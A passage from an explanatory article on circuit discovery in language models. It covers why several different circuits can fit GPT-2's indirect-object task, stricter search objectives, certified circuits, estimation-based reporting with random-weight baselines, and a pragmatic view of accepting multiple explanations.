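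For indirect objects, the evidence is less clear. Mahale shows that the circuit from one published procedure can't be substituted for the circuit from another. Chen and colleagues show that very different circuits can each do the task with the rest of the model set to zero, but this doesn't show what each circuit does in the intact model. Patching the same intermediate signal, such as the position of the repeated name, into each circuit would show whether they use it in the same way.

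### Stricter tests

Some of the multiplicity comes from lenient tests. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with another method, Edge Pruning, using two objectives. On the indirect object task, the lowest overlap between two runs was 0.064 when circuits only had to give the right answer, and 0.340 when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. On a task about documenting computer code, the figures were 0.109 and 0.344. Chen and colleagues suggest that the stricter objective keeps connections unrelated to the task. Even so, it excludes many of the circuits that the looser one accepts.

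A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on which connections researchers keep when they run it. Some keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, and others keep only the connections that the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that the first approach could raise apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

More interventions would also help, as in the two-pathway case, but they can't guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues' 159 placements passed every patching test in the set. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a flexible enough mapping between an algorithm and a network can pass patching tests even when the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

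### Guarantees of stability

Another response is to keep only the parts of a circuit that survive changes to the data. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a discovery method 1,000 times, each time deleting every example with probability *p*. They include a connection if it appears in more than a share τ of such runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise leave it undecided. Undecided connections don't enter the circuit. With 99.9% confidence, each decision then stays the same after any *r* additions, deletions or substitutions in the original data set, where

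$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor .$$

For example, with τ at 0.95 and *p* at 0.6, the guarantee covers one change. To cover 59 changes at the same τ, each run must delete about 99% of the examples, so strong guarantees require large data sets.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG alone needed 30% of the model's connections to reach its best accuracy of 100%. The certified circuit reached 100% with 12.9% of the connections. On prompts from a different distribution, the certified circuit still needed fewer connections, 48.7% compared with 80% for EAP-IG alone.

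The guarantee covers changes to the data but doesn't rule out other circuits. In the two-pathway network, a method that always returned the same pathway, whether *A* or *B*, would earn a perfect certificate. A certificate also can't resolve disagreements between methods, such as the low overlap that Li and Subramani found between EAP-IG and relevance patching.

### Treating an explanation as an estimate

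*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating circuit discovery as statistical estimation. Researchers would state which questions an explanation has to answer, which explanations they are considering, and how they measure errors. The expected error of an explanation *e* is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\big)\right],$$

where *q* is a question, such as what the output would be if a certain head had a different value, and *D* is the size of the error. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest expected error. If several tie, researchers should report all of them. For the two-pathway network under the ordinary test, the proper report is that *A* alone, *B* alone, and the two together all fit the evidence.

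Collecting more prompts reduces random error but can't break a tie between explanations that answer all the chosen questions equally well. Breaking the tie takes new questions or a narrower set of candidate explanations. Narrowing the set requires an assumption, which researchers should state.

The paper also recommends running the same analysis on networks that can't contain the mechanism, such as copies with random weights. In one of its tests, simple classifiers trained on BERT's activations could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. This check guards against finding a mechanism where none exists, but it doesn't help in choosing between two explanations that both outperform the random copies.

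Mahale's rule for reporting is to list the analyses that a competent researcher could defend and accept a claim only if a large enough share of them lead to it. The most lenient threshold Mahale considered was 80%, but the most common claim about GPT-2's indirect object circuit followed from 41.1% of the analyses.

### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether uniqueness is necessary. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Similarly, an explanation of a network might be good enough if it lets people predict or control the network's behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this pragmatic view. It adds that identifiability still matters for those who believe a network implements one true algorithm, because they need evidence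 that singles out that algorithm.

On the pragmatic view, researchers have to state what an explanation is for, because explanations that are equally good for one purpose may not be equally good for another. In the two-pathway network, knowing about *A* alone is enough to predict the normal output but not to switch the behaviour off, because removing *A* leaves the output unchanged. Likewise, a circuit that chooses the right name may be enough to predict GPT-2's answers on similar sentences, but a researcher who wants to stop the model from retrieving a name also has to find the heads that would compensate.
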